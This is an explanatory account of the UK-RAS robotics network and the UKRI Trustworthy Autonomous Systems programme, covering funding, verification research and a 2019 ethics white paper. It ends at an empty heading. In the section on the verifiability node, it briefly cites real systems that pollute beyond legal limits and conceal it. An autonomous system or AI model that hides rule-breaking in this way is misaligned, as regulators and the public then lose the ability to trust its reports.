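# The UK-RAS Network and the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

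## The UK-RAS Network and its work on trust and safety, 2015 to 2019

The UK-RAS Network began coordinating robotics research across British universities in 2015. In 2020, public funders launched the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, with about £33 million for a hub at Southampton and six research consortia, to fund research into whether people can rely on machines and software that act with little or no supervision. The two bodies shared a funder and some researchers, and UK-RAS has taken some credit for TAS. The description of the network's 2023 grant, on the University of Manchester's research pages, lists TAS among the investments that followed from its public engagement and support for policymakers. This is UK-RAS's own account, and testing it requires looking first at what the network did about trust and safety before TAS existed.

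### Robots, funders and network grants

RAS stands for robotics and autonomous systems, the British funders' name for the field. Most of the difficulty over trust comes from the systems' autonomy. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), distinguished autonomy from automation. An automated machine repeats a well-defined task in a predictable place such as a factory, while an autonomous system can learn and adapt, within set limits, to situations its designers did not anticipate. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the committee that the vast majority of robotic systems at the time were only automated.

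The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is Britain's main public funder of research in those subjects. It is now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together seven research councils, Innovate UK and Research England, a body for English universities.

EPSRC funded UK-RAS as a network. Under the rules in UKRI's *Network grants*, the money covers the leaders' time, workshops, administration and travel, with travel usually the largest item. UKRI's *EPSRC network grant* (2023) states that "Network grants do not fund research." A research grant pays for the research itself, including researchers' salaries. The network grant rules are more recent than UK-RAS and do not fit it exactly, since they limit a network to three years without renewal, and EPSRC funded UK-RAS again in 2019 and 2023. On broadly these terms, UK-RAS could bring together people who worked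 on trust, publish their views and present them to politicians, but it could not hire a team to find out whether a particular robot was safe.

### The founding of UK-RAS

EPSRC established the network in March 2015 and launched it formally on 24 June at the Science Museum in London, after a public lecture on robot ethics. The University of Bristol, in *New network will boost UK robotics capability*, said the network would provide academic leadership in RAS, work more closely with industry, and coordinate eight EPSRC-funded facilities and the centres that trained doctoral students. Apart from mentioning the lecture, the announcement did not discuss safety or trust. Science minister Jo Johnson talked about growth and skilled jobs, and Guang-Zhong Yang, the network's first chair and a surgical robotics specialist at Imperial College London, talked about Britain's competitive edge.

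UK-RAS had twelve founding members: Bristol Robotics Laboratory (which the University of Bristol runs with the University of the West of England), Edinburgh, Heriot-Watt, Imperial, Leeds, Liverpool, Loughborough, Oxford, Sheffield, Southampton, University College London and Warwick. In *Southampton to provide major boost to UK robotics and autonomous systems capability* (2015), Southampton, the future home of the TAS hub, offered its work on unmanned aircraft and ORCHID, a programme under the computer scientist Nick Jennings on how people and software agents can work together, for instance in disaster response. TAS would later fund research on similar questions. Southampton's eventual partners in the hub, Nottingham and King's College London, were not founders. Neither was York, where two of the five people who wrote the network's main paper on ethics were based.

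According to Robohub's *EPSRC UK-RAS Network*, £25 million of government capital spending paid for the eight facilities, which covered transport, healthcare, manufacturing and unmanned systems. The government put another £19 million into four doctoral centres, at Edinburgh, Bristol, Oxford and Loughborough. All this needed coordination, but ministers never set up the national RAS Leadership Council they had promised in March 2015. The following year, the research councils complained to MPs that Britain still had "isolated pockets of excellence". UK-RAS was a partial substitute for the Leadership Council, because it could coordinate universities but had no authority over government or industry.

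By 2019 the network had 28 partner universities. That April, EPSRC gave it another three-year grant, to run until 2022. According to Lynn (2019) in *Funding boost for EPSRC UK-RAS network*, the money was for stronger ties with industry, fellowships, management of the national facilities, more public engagement and support for the government's Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund. Lynn also said that a white paper on technology, ethics and AI would follow.

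Members then elected Robert Richardson of Leeds as chair, and Yang moved to chair the network's Strategic Advisory Board. Richardson builds robots that inspect pipes and other infrastructure, and he later took part in TAS. Robotics Tomorrow's *Professor Robert Richardson Elected New Chair of ESPRC UK-Robotics & Autonomous Systems* (2019) reported that his stated priority was to set up new research themes in fundamental robotics. The other leadership posts announced with his covered public engagement, white papers, doctoral training, government policy, industry and the shared equipment, but not safety or ethics.

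### Evidence to Parliament

UK-RAS worked on trust in these years mostly by asking specialists to write for it. The clearest early example is its submission to the Commons inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence, which opened in March 2016 and received 67 written submissions. UK-RAS told MPs that verification and validation of autonomous systems was "extremely challenging" because engineers increasingly designed these systems to go on learning after deployment. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee used the remark in its report's chapter on ethics and law. The committee also cited UK-RAS on the need for governance frameworks, and alongside a suggestion that AI might need a regulator like the Civil Aviation Authority.

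EPSRC and UK-RAS asked Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, for a paper on the inquiry's fourth question, about social, legal and ethical issues, and an abridged version went into the network's response, according to the abstract of Winfield's *Written evidence submitted to the UK Parliamentary Select Committee* (2016). The passages on safety and governance that the committee cited all come from part 4 of the UK-RAS submission, so they were probably Winfield's text or a shortened version of it.

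Winfield also submitted the full text under his own name, as *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*. He argued that ethical principles should inform technical standards, and that those standards should support regulation. His model was airliners, which passengers trust partly because the designers are good, but also because regulators certify aircraft strictly and investigators examine accidents in detail.

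Winfield explained why nobody could yet certify a learning machine in the same way. Engineers verify a system on the assumption that its behaviour will not change, but a system that learns changes its behaviour by definition, so the verification no longer holds once it has learned something. He also described the "black box" problem, that engineers cannot examine the structure of a trained artificial neural network to discover why it makes a particular decision. He thought researchers might solve the verification problem. He suggested avoiding the black box problem by building AI without neural networks, but developers have since overwhelmingly chosen to use them.

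Winfield wanted a group, perhaps a Royal Commission, to work out what governance Britain needed. The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. This recommendation is hard to credit to UK-RAS, because research centres at Oxford and Cambridge and the innovation charity Nesta had proposed similar bodies. At the inquiry, UK-RAS did present verification to Parliament as an unsolved problem, four years before TAS began.

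### The verification network

EPSRC was meanwhile funding a separate network on that problem, the UK Verification and Validation Network. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist then at Liverpool who later worked in TAS, set out its plans in *Verification & Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). The network would have three years of funding from September 2015 to connect researchers who used methods as different as simulation, mathematical proof and trials with users. Its *About us* page defines verification as making sure a system matches its requirements. Validation means confirming that the finished system behaves as intended where it will operate. A delivery robot could pass verification and fail validation if its designers had written down the wrong requirements.

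Robert Merrifield of Imperial held a seat for UK-RAS on this network's advisory group. The University of Liverpool's *Organisation* page lists him alongside people from EPSRC, Innovate UK, the nuclear company Sellafield and a British Standards committee on robots. The overlap in membership is better evidence of joint work than the advisory seat, which is weak evidence on its own. Seven of the ten people on Fisher's steering group, including Winfield, came from institutions that had founded UK-RAS.

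Fisher's network also shows what a network grant pays for. In its first months it ran a workshop in Liverpool and a winter school at York, and gave bursaries to doctoral students, according to the University of Liverpool's *Activities* page. A meeting on law and regulation followed in London in February 2016. A separate EPSRC grant, Verifiable Autonomy, funded research by Fisher and Winfield, who led the project with Sandor Veres of Sheffield. The project employed researchers, and Winfield's laboratory used its share of the grant to build robots that could behave ethically, according to Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Robot Ethics*.

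The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York was the largest British effort on the safety of autonomous systems before TAS, and it belonged to neither network. The safety engineer John McDermid led it, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, pledged £10 million and the university £2 million (University of York, 2017). According to *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, it ran from 2018 to 2023 and funded 26 demonstration projects on assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

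### The 2019 white paper on ethics

McDermid and Winfield co-wrote the network's most substantial work on trust from this period, *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. It appeared around the start of July 2019 and is presumably the white paper promised in the April announcement. Their co-authors were Zoë Porter, a philosophy researcher at York, Vincent Müller, a philosopher at Leeds, and Tony Pipe, a roboticist at the University of the West of England. They wrote for people who design and operate robots and aimed to be "pragmatic, rather than philosophical".

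They start with seven concerns. Bias can be fatal, because a driverless car trained on ethnically skewed images may fail to recognise some people as human. Deception arises when a robot behaves as if it had feelings and a vulnerable user grows attached to it. On employment, they knew of Australian quarries where automation threatened the jobs of operators who were mostly Aboriginal women, so the losses fell on one of the country's most disadvantaged groups. Opacity prevents people from scrutinising decisions and correcting unfair ones. Oversight is about whether operators can understand and manage the machines they are responsible for. Privacy covers data such as a car's record of its owner's journeys, which a stalker could use. Under safety, they note that a new machine may lower the total risk but shift some of it onto different people, which accident statistics can hide.

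These concerns can conflict. An autonomous combine harvester may put farm workers out of a job but also keep them out of one of Britain's most dangerous occupations. The authors offer some principles to help, but warn that they are not a recipe. One is distributive justice, the idea that a society should share out goods, and here risks, in a way it can defend. This need not rule out the machines in the quarries if displaced workers get retraining and a fair chance of better jobs. The authors understood that workers in the Australian case did get retraining. Another principle is reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases against each other until they agree. The authors suggest doing this in design reviews, though they admit in a footnote that, in at least one author's experience, reviews rarely leave time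 for it. They also recommend participatory design, which involves the eventual users in the design process.

The most useful of the principles is "ought implies can", which the paper attributes to Kant. It means that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Suppose a shipping company moves its captains ashore to watch over vessels from a remote centre. One captain per ship would probably cost too much, so each captain must watch several, and the company still expects them to keep every ship safe. If nobody can follow that many vessels closely enough to step in when something goes wrong, the company has given the captain an impossible duty and has to change the design, for example the level of automation.

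The UK-RAS Network paper uses the principle to set a requirement that the designer must meet before the ship sails and that engineers can test, not only to excuse the captain after a collision. Volvo had already run experiments on whether safety drivers could and would take over emergency braking from a car.

The authors then discuss four issues that they considered neglected or controversial. The first is whether a robot can be a moral agent to which people may delegate responsibility. They leave this open, but insist on asking whether a machine should be called a moral agent if doing so frees its developers or operators from responsibility. Winfield had taken a firmer position as one of the drafters of EPSRC's 2010 principles of robotics, which state that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents".

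The authors discuss assurance and regulation using the York programme's list of critical barriers, which includes the verification of neural networks and the handover of control from machine to human. Until these barriers are overcome, a permissive regulator may let unsafe systems into use, and a restrictive one may keep out safe systems that would do some good. The authors ask, without answering, whether a regulator may ever approve a system knowing that no adequate method exists for assuring it, and whether the answer changes if the system is a care robot that would let a frail person go on living at home.

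Their third issue is organisational ethics. Professional codes address the individual engineer, but organisations build and run robots, so the authors ask what ethical governance of a whole company would look like. The last issue is who should decide whether a system's benefits justify its risks. When the people who benefit are also the people at risk, they can decide for themselves. When they are different people, or very many people are involved, the state usually regulates on the public's behalf, as it does with the driverless trains of London's Docklands Light Railway. Machines that learn complicate this. For example, the authors ask whether a car's owner should be able to refuse new behaviour that the car picks up from other cars.

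Their worked example is the Boeing 737 Max, two of which had crashed in the months before they wrote. Boeing's engineers probably never thought of the aircraft's MCAS software as autonomous, but it made decisions about stalling without involving the pilots. On the Indonesian flight, the crew overrode it several times and still lost the aircraft, which is a failure of handover. Press reports that the American regulator had relied too heavily on Boeing in certifying the aircraft raised the questions of governance and of who decides. The final accident reports had not yet been published, and the authors declined to speculate further about causes.

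Near the end, the UK-RAS Network authors note that AI researchers use the term "AI safety" quite differently from safety engineers. Their example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and American universities about how learning systems can produce results that nobody wanted. The UK-RAS Network authors do not explain the difference. Roughly, a safety engineer starts from the harm a particular machine could do in a particular place and asks for evidence that the risk is acceptable, while the AI researchers were studying how a learning process goes wrong in general. The UK-RAS Network authors thought the two groups needed to work together. They dealt only with AI built for specific tasks and set aside artificial general intelligence.

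The paper gives examples but few instructions for designers. The authors intended a companion document to explore some of the issues in more depth and provide "more specific guidance on ethics for RAS".

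## How the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme was created, 2019 to 2021

Less than four months after the UK-RAS paper on ethics appeared, the government announced £34 million for research into many of the same problems. The idea for the programme had come through Big Ideas, a scheme in which EPSRC collects suggestions for research too large for an ordinary grant.

### From Big Ideas to the Strategic Priorities Fund

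Big Ideas has no budget of its own. A researcher or company fills in a plain-language form with a 30-word pitch, an explanation of why the idea matters and a rough cost to the nearest £5 million. EPSRC looks for ideas with a "wow factor" that will excite ministers and the public. An internal panel meets three times a year to check that ideas are eligible and fit EPSRC's strategy. Those that pass go to EPSRC's Science, Engineering and Technology Board, which picks some for further work and may find them a mentor or suggest another source of money. EPSRC described this procedure in guidance from 2022, and it may have worked a little differently when TAS went through it.

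The submitter gives up control of the idea, and EPSRC may develop it however it likes and invite other people to lead it. If the idea attracts funding, EPSRC holds an open competition, and the submitter may receive no money. Most ideas are never funded this way, according to UKRI's *Big Ideas initiative*, which gives TAS as its example of one that was.

The money came from UKRI's Strategic Priorities Fund. UKRI's *Strategic Priorities Fund* puts the total at £830 million across 34 programmes, an average of about £24 million each, which TAS exceeded. UKRI explained in its plans for evaluating the fund that it was meant for programmes too expensive for a single research council but too small for the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, the government's scheme for research tied to industrial goals. It was also meant for research that crossed the boundaries between disciplines. UKRI planned to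 agree a list of priorities with government departments and encouraged bidders to address them, so a department's existing interest in the subject could help a bid, as could a good scientific case.

### The announcement and the two calls

UKRI held a town hall meeting about TAS on 18 October 2019, eight days before ministers publicly announced the programme. Academics, companies and government representatives attended. According to UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment* for a later TAS call, the meeting was partly meant to introduce people from different disciplines to each other, because UKRI would fund only multidisciplinary teams.

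Science minister Chris Skidmore announced the programme on 26 October 2019, and talked mainly about care robots. The press release, reproduced in SystemTek's *Care robots could revolutionise UK care system and provide staff extra support*, described robots that could help an elderly person up after a fall or make sure they took their medication. The government called TAS the country's biggest research programme devoted entirely to making autonomous systems safe and trustworthy. It also forecast that self-driving cars would create 320,000 British jobs. UKAuthority reported that the £34 million would be available over five years.

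Care robots were a small part of what UKRI then asked researchers to study. The emphasis probably reflects the government's priorities at the time, which included five more years of healthy life for everyone. Ministers also treated trust mostly as an obstacle, since people would not use robots they distrusted. But a system is trusted if people rely on it and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, and a programme that increased trust without making systems more trustworthy would make people less safe. The government did promise to overcome distrust by showing that the machines were ethical and safe, and UKRI's calls covered both trust and trustworthiness.

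UKRI split the programme into a coordinating hub and several research consortia called nodes. The hub call, reproduced in ARPAS-UK's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, offered up to £11.7 million for up to four years from 1 June 2020, with outline proposals due on 12 December 2019. The node call was also open by that day, which is the date on the University of Cambridge's notice to its researchers, *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019). UKRI offered up to £20.5 million for seven nodes of about £3 million each, to run for 42 months from 1 October 2020, according to My Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes*.

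Each node was to cover one of seven topics, which EPSRC's *Research Community Update* (2020) listed as trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation. Outlines were due on 20 February 2020, more than three months before UKRI announced the hub, so applicants for the nodes had to promise to work with a hub without knowing which universities would run it.

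### The hub and the six nodes

The University of Southampton won the hub, with Nottingham and King's College London as partners and the computer scientist Sarvapali Ramchurn as its leader. The university announced the £11.7 million award on 4 June 2020 in *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. More than 60 organisations signed up as partners, and *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* lists the BBC, Microsoft Research and Boeing among them. Less than a year earlier, the UK-RAS paper had used Boeing's 737 Max as its worked example of what can go wrong.

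The hub could also award grants. According to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022), £4 million of its own funding was for "pump-priming" projects, small grants to get new research started. In slides for a defence workshop, Stuart Middleton of Southampton said that any British research organisation could apply for between £50,000 and £150,000, and that the hub expected to fund 25 to 80 projects (Middleton, 2021). Unlike UK-RAS, whose network grant paid for meetings and administration, the hub could pay researchers to fill gaps it found in the research.

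UKRI announced the six nodes on 5 November 2020, according to *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems projects* in Controls, Drives & Automation. UKRI listed their leaders as follows.

| Node | Leader | University |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |
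| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |

Hastie and Ramamoorthy both belonged to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, so one centre had won two of the six nodes. Hastie's team wanted to use psychology to predict when people lose trust in a machine unnecessarily, for example in an autonomous wheelchair, and to find out how the machine could regain it. Ramamoorthy's team focused on regulation and planned software tools for regulators and developers, along with a better account of how and why autonomous systems fail, according to the centre's *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes*.

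UKRI (2021) set out the programme's three objectives in a later call for proposals. The first was to build a connected community of British researchers from many disciplines. The second was to do leading fundamental research with real-world benefits. The third was advocacy and engagement, including "a clear single point of contact for TAS expertise".

UK-RAS already did much of what the first and third objectives describe, for robotics as a whole. How far its role overlapped with the hub's depends on what "TAS expertise" means. If it means the programme's own expertise, UKRI only wanted a single point of contact for the hub and six nodes. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page from Nottingham, supports this reading by calling the hub the programme's "shop window". If it means expertise in the subject, a government department with a question about safe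 robots now had two official bodies to ask. King's College London used this wider sense, describing the objective as a British "focal point" for regulators, policymakers, companies and the public on the whole theme of trustworthy autonomous systems. UKRI does not seem to have said how the hub and UK-RAS should divide such enquiries.

### The missing seventh node

Responsibility was the topic without a node. Lancaster University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Security Node* still lists a responsibility node among those the security team "will" work with, so the text probably comes from Lancaster's application. King's College London wrote of seven nodes in April 2022, and the University of Edinburgh's *Ram Ramamoorthy and colleagues explore specifying for trustworthiness* (2024) still described seven, including responsibility, in January 2024. These descriptions repeat the original plan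 and are not evidence that a seventh node ever existed.

UKRI has given no public reason for the change. It presented the six nodes in November 2020 without mentioning a seventh. In February 2021 it opened a separate call for research on responsibility, without mentioning the earlier plan. In its equality assessment, UKRI had to state how it had developed this call, and said only that it had consulted various stakeholders and taken advice from the programme's advisory board.

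The most likely explanation is that no application on responsibility satisfied the assessors, but this is a guess based on a hint in the new call. UKRI asked for ways to identify who is responsible for what an autonomous system does, and warned applicants not to propose general work on "responsible research and innovation", the practice of thinking about the social effects of research while doing it. Assessors were to mark applications on whether they kept the two apart. UKRI may well have added the warning after reading earlier applications that confused them.

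The budget is consistent with UKRI having moved the seventh node's money to the new call on responsibility, but does not show that it did. Six nodes at about £3 million each cost £18 million, which leaves £2.5 million of the £20.5 million. The new call offered up to £3 million. The six nodes, the call and the hub's £11.7 million add up to £32.7 million, within the £33.7 million that UKRI gives as the programme's total. These sums are approximate, since University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020) puts one node slightly above the planned size.

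The 2021 call offered up to four grants of £400,000 to £700,000, for 30 months from 1 January 2022. Applicants had until 13 May 2021. UKRI suggested that they look at several kinds of responsibility, which can exist separately. For example, when a driverless car hits someone, the software may have caused the collision and the manufacturer may have to pay for it, but it may be unclear whether anyone deserves blame. Winning teams had to put the programme's name in their project titles and work with the hub and nodes.

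UKRI funded three projects, not four. Lars Kunze at Oxford led one, with Leeds, York and University College London, on systems that operate for years and change over that time, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*. Shannon Vallor and Ibrahim Habli led the other two, and Riley's episode of the hub's podcast, *AI & Taking Responsibility*, introduced them alongside Kunze. Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, wanted to design systems that are more answerable to the people who rely on them. The University of Edinburgh put her grant at just over £559,000.

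Habli's project at York is the closest to the 2019 UK-RAS paper. The team proposed what the University of York calls a responsibility assurance case, which uses evidence to argue that responsibility for a system has been fully traced and allocated. The shipping company in the UK-RAS paper would presumably struggle to write one, because it expects one captain on shore to keep several vessels safe.

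If the three responsibility grants stayed within the call's limits, they cost at most £2.1 million in total, less than any other topic was supposed to get. They funded three separate projects, which started 14 months after the nodes.

### Who can claim the credit

UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme* traces TAS to a "community-led submission" to Big Ideas. UK-RAS claims in the grant description on the University of Manchester's pages that its own work "led to" TAS and to an Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund initiative on robots for a safer world.

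Both accounts can be true because they describe different stages. The proposal reached EPSRC through Big Ideas, while UK-RAS claims to have helped create the conditions for such a proposal to succeed. It might have done so in two ways. A community can only lead a submission if it is organised, and the network had been organising British roboticists since 2015. The Strategic Priorities Fund also favoured bids that matched departments' priorities, so persuading officials to care about autonomous systems would have made a bid like this one easier to win.

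The wording of the TAS idea is some evidence that UK-RAS influenced it. In its summary of TAS in the Ideas Bank, a list of the ideas it chose to develop, EPSRC argues that people will never trust these systems without fundamental advances in their "design, development, verification and validation". UK-RAS had raised verification and validation with MPs in 2016. But Michael Fisher's verification network and the York assurance programme were working on the same or a closely related problem, so the wording could have come from any of the three.

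There is no public record of who submitted the idea. Nine of the 13 ideas in the bank have a named person as their contact, but the contact for TAS is the hub, which did not exist until 2020 and so cannot have been the submitter. EPSRC staff may also have helped to create the idea, as they did with some others in the bank. There is no public record that UK-RAS backed the submission, although EPSRC's 2022 guidance encouraged networks to submit ideas.

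Southampton, Bristol, Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt, which led the hub and three of the nodes, had all been founding members of UK-RAS. That does not settle the matter either, because the network had 28 partner universities by 2019 and almost any set of winners would have included several partners. The four universities also won their grants in open competition, after EPSRC had secured the money.

UK-RAS also had an obvious interest in claiming some of the credit when it described a new grant. It plausibly helped to make the case for research on trust, and its evidence to Parliament is a documented example, but nothing public supports the stronger claim that it "led to" the programme. EPSRC may be able to check, because it asks submitters to name everyone who helped to develop the idea on its Big Ideas form, at least in the 2022 version.

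## Research, shared people and division of work, 2020 to 2024

The TAS nodes started work in November 2020. The verifiability node had the closest tie to UK-RAS because the network's chair, Robert Richardson, took part in it.

### The verifiability node

Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), including Richardson and Michael Fisher, set out the node's aims in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*. People tend to trust an ordinary machine if it is reliable, meaning it keeps working as it should. When a machine makes its own decisions, they also need to know that it is deciding for their benefit, which the authors call "beneficiality". Their example is the killer robot in the film *The Terminator*, which people would prefer to be less reliable. They also mention real systems that pollute more than the law allows and conceal it.

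The cheating car in the pollution example might suit its owner very well, so engineers have to decide whose benefit counts before they can check for it. Mousavi and colleagues refer only to "our benefit".

Checking beneficiality also means checking why a system acts. Fisher's group had worked on this in the earlier Verifiable Autonomy project, according to the Autonomy and Verification Network, a research group active at Manchester. The project used software agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Engineers can read such an agent's intentions, which they cannot do in the same way with a neural network, and check automatically whether the agent could ever choose to do something illegal or unethical.

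Mousavi and colleagues argue that no single method can verify a whole autonomous system. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide for developers, illustrates why with robot vacuum cleaners. The guide comes from RAIN, a nuclear robotics hub outside both UK-RAS and TAS. An automatic cleaner follows the same path every time, an adaptive one may spend longer where the floor is dirtiest, and an autonomous one might decide not to clean at all because someone is asleep. Testers can check a fixed path by running the cleaner, but no set of trials covers every reason an autonomous cleaner might have for not cleaning.

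Mathematical proof can cover every case, but often only for a simplified model of the robot. Trials with the real robot are realistic but will miss some situations, and simulation falls between the two. RAIN recommends combining all three and saving the strictest methods for the components whose failure would matter most. It also recommends monitoring the robot in use, because conditions may differ from what the robot's designers assumed.

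RAIN suggests adding a "governor" to check components that are hard to analyse, such as neural networks. The governor is a simpler component that checks their output before the robot acts on it. A network could then interpret a camera image but could not move a robot arm on its own. This is a more practical answer to the black box problem than Winfield's 2016 suggestion to avoid neural networks, although a governor can only catch the kinds of mistake its designers thought of.

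The University of Liverpool's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Group* records that Fisher and his colleague Louise Dennis, another author of the node's overview, both held RAIN's grant at Liverpool from 2017 to 2021. So the idea of combining methods predates TAS. The node was meant to contribute the theory that connects these methods. A proof about a robot's software and a simulation of its arm use different mathematical languages, so engineers need a way to tell whether the two results are about the same robot and can support each other.

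The node's long-term vision, which Mousavi and colleagues described but had not built, was a "verified autonomy store". A developer would submit a component, such as a route planner, and the store would verify it thoroughly before offering it to others. Buyers would get the software along with models of it, a list of the platforms and environments it suits, and the evidence that it works. The store would check the component again after each update and add results from real use. Verification is very expensive, but the store would spread the cost over many users. The hard part would be verifying combinations, because two safe components can be unsafe together.

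They tried their methods on two shared cases, a firefighting drone and a robot arm that helps people dress. For the dressing robot, they combined several models into one specification. By the time of the overview, they had also designed languages for stating what a robot must do and where it can operate, developed an algorithm that looks for anomalies while a system is running, and formally verified some rules for autonomous systems. These are useful parts of a method, but they fall well short of full verification of the drone or the dressing robot.

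### The other nodes and their shared roadmap

Before engineers can verify a system, someone has to write down what it should do. Researchers from all parts of TAS discussed this at a workshop in September 2021. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) developed the discussion into a roadmap of ten open problems. Three of the six node leaders, Mousavi, Subramanian Ramamoorthy and Shane Windsor, co-wrote it. Six of the problems correspond to the subjects of the six nodes, so the roadmap is also a guide to what the programme was working on ten months after the nodes started.

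Driving illustrates the general problem. The Highway Code tells drivers to return to the left as soon as they can after overtaking, without cutting in. A human learner picks up what this means from an instructor, but a driverless car needs a distance or a rule for working one out. The Code also tells drivers not to make others slow down when pulling out, which a driverless car can only obey if it can predict what the other drivers will do.

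The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Functionality, at Bristol, studied systems whose functions change over time, such as drones that use machine learning to work out new ways of landing in unpredictable wind. Abeywickrama and colleagues found that none of the main aviation standards covered such drones, because the standards rely on engineers settling the requirements before the first flight. They called for certification that continues while the system is in use.

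Three researchers who had co-written the roadmap then worked with engineers from the consultancy Frazer-Nash on a way to assess such systems. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) sorted the qualities that make a system trustworthy into eight categories, from reliability to ethics, and outlined an assessment process. The researchers noted that standards existed for correct driving, but that standards for the ethics of driving decisions were only beginning to appear, if they existed at all.

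The resilience node at York planned a toolbox of methods for engineering resilient systems. The University of York's *UKRI trustworthy autonomous systems node in resilience* lists law, philosophy and psychology among the node's disciplines. The roadmap's problem for resilience is how to describe human behaviour to a machine. Psychologists have found that people who feel they belong to the same group are more likely to help each other in an emergency. A rescue robot might cooperate better with people if it took this into account, but Abeywickrama and colleagues treat how to build a sense of group identity into software as an open question.

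The roadmap problem closest to the work of Helen Hastie's trust node at Heriot-Watt is how a machine should adapt to the person it is helping. A mobility aid for a disabled child has to learn how much help the child needs, but that amount changes as the child grows, so a model that was accurate last year may now make the aid do too much.

The security node at Lancaster studied how to protect systems when their surroundings and the threats to them keep changing. TAS-S's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* divides the work into securing a system's environment, its operations and its users' environment. The project ran until April 2024 and its partners included Airbus, BAE Systems and NATO, according to Cranfield University. According to the roadmap, the problem is also social, because rescue agencies have to share a great deal of data after a disaster, and encryption is little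 use if they do not trust each other enough to share it.

Heriot-Watt University's *High-integrity software-intensive systems* explains that researchers in the Edinburgh-led governance node wanted to develop regulation alongside the systems. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that most system failures come from mistakes by the people and organisations around the machine. They conclude that regulators should map who is responsible for what before asking for software tools.

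The remaining four problems concern explanations, changing specifications, incomplete specifications and conflicting demands. Incomplete specifications can cause odd failures. For example, if engineers ask a program to design a warehouse robot that never hits a wall, but do not specify that walls cannot move, the program may report that the task is impossible because a wall could hit the robot. Conflicting demands are harder to fix. A driverless car in a crowded market square is safest if it waits until everyone has gone, but that could take all day. A human driver would creep forward, but it is difficult to specify how much of this risk is acceptable.

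The roadmap is good evidence that the nodes worked together. It is a modest research result, since it is a list of questions with suggestions for approaching them.

### The hub's grants and training

The hub planned two calls a year for pump-priming grants of £50,000 to £150,000. Middleton said the grants would fund, among other things, early-career projects, industry-led projects, exchanges and business incubators. He put the budget at up to £5 million, while King's College London put it at £4 million. Both figures are probably right, because Middleton's is the full economic cost of the projects and UKRI normally pays 80% of that. Dividing £4 million by the largest and smallest grants gives a range of 27 to 80 projects, so the hub's forecast of 25 to 80 probably came from this arithmetic rather than an estimate of demand.

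The hub also planned to invite "grand challenges" from researchers worldwide. It would sift them with the nodes and its partners, and might develop them into new calls. Middleton compared this to Big Ideas, the EPSRC scheme that had produced TAS.

Much of the hub's other work was in training and policy. The hub planned a network for doctoral students, industrial internships and fellowships, and a Syllabus Lab to write new teaching material. Middleton also said the hub regularly contributed to government consultations and expert reports.

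### UK-RAS task groups and white papers

At the same time, UK-RAS was trying to organise its members around particular issues. In November 2019 it invited them to set up strategic task groups, each with at least three institutions, which would identify gaps in research, write white papers, run events and try to influence policy. Up to £150,000 was available for all the groups together over two years (RoboticsTomorrow, *Call For EPSRC UK-RAS Strategic Task Groups*, 2019), an amount the TAS hub could give to a single pump-priming project.

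The network chose five groups, which had an average of £30,000 each if they used the whole pot. The Skills and Education group, led by Sheffield, the Open University and Edinburgh, planned a hackathon, a national conference and a white paper. York's Assuring Autonomy programme joined it as a partner because people need the right skills to introduce robots safely, according to University of York's *AAIP joins new UK-RAS Network Strategic Task Group* (2020). The Legged Robotics group brought together researchers from Oxford, Edinburgh, Leeds and University College London. It held webinars in late 2020, including one with RAIN that featured a talk about taking the four-legged robot Spot into Chernobyl, according to Oxford Robotics Institute's *UK-RAS Legged Robotics Task Group*.

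UK-RAS published white papers on skills and on surgical robots in July 2021. RoboticsTomorrow's *UK Robotics* (2021) described them as a plan for skills, education and regulation. A paper on legged robots followed in July 2022. Automation Magazine's *New whitepapers set out vision for widespread adoption of robotics* mentions that the skills paper dealt with training people to work safely beside robots. Unlike the 2019 paper, none of the three took ethics as its main subject.

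The 2019 ethics paper was supposed to have a companion giving designers more specific guidance, but it does not seem to have appeared. The nearest equivalents came from York, where two of the five authors worked. The University of York's *From Ethical Principles to the Ethically-Informed Engineering of Autonomous Systems* reports that the Assuring Autonomy programme brought together engineers, ethicists and regulatory specialists in January 2021 to discuss the same gap. Zoë Porter, one of the 2019 authors, later proposed with colleagues a structured way to argue that a system is ethically acceptable overall. Chance and colleagues cite this as an example of emerging work on ethical assurance. If the companion was never written, one reason may be that its likely authors had better funding to do the work elsewhere.

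### Researchers in both bodies

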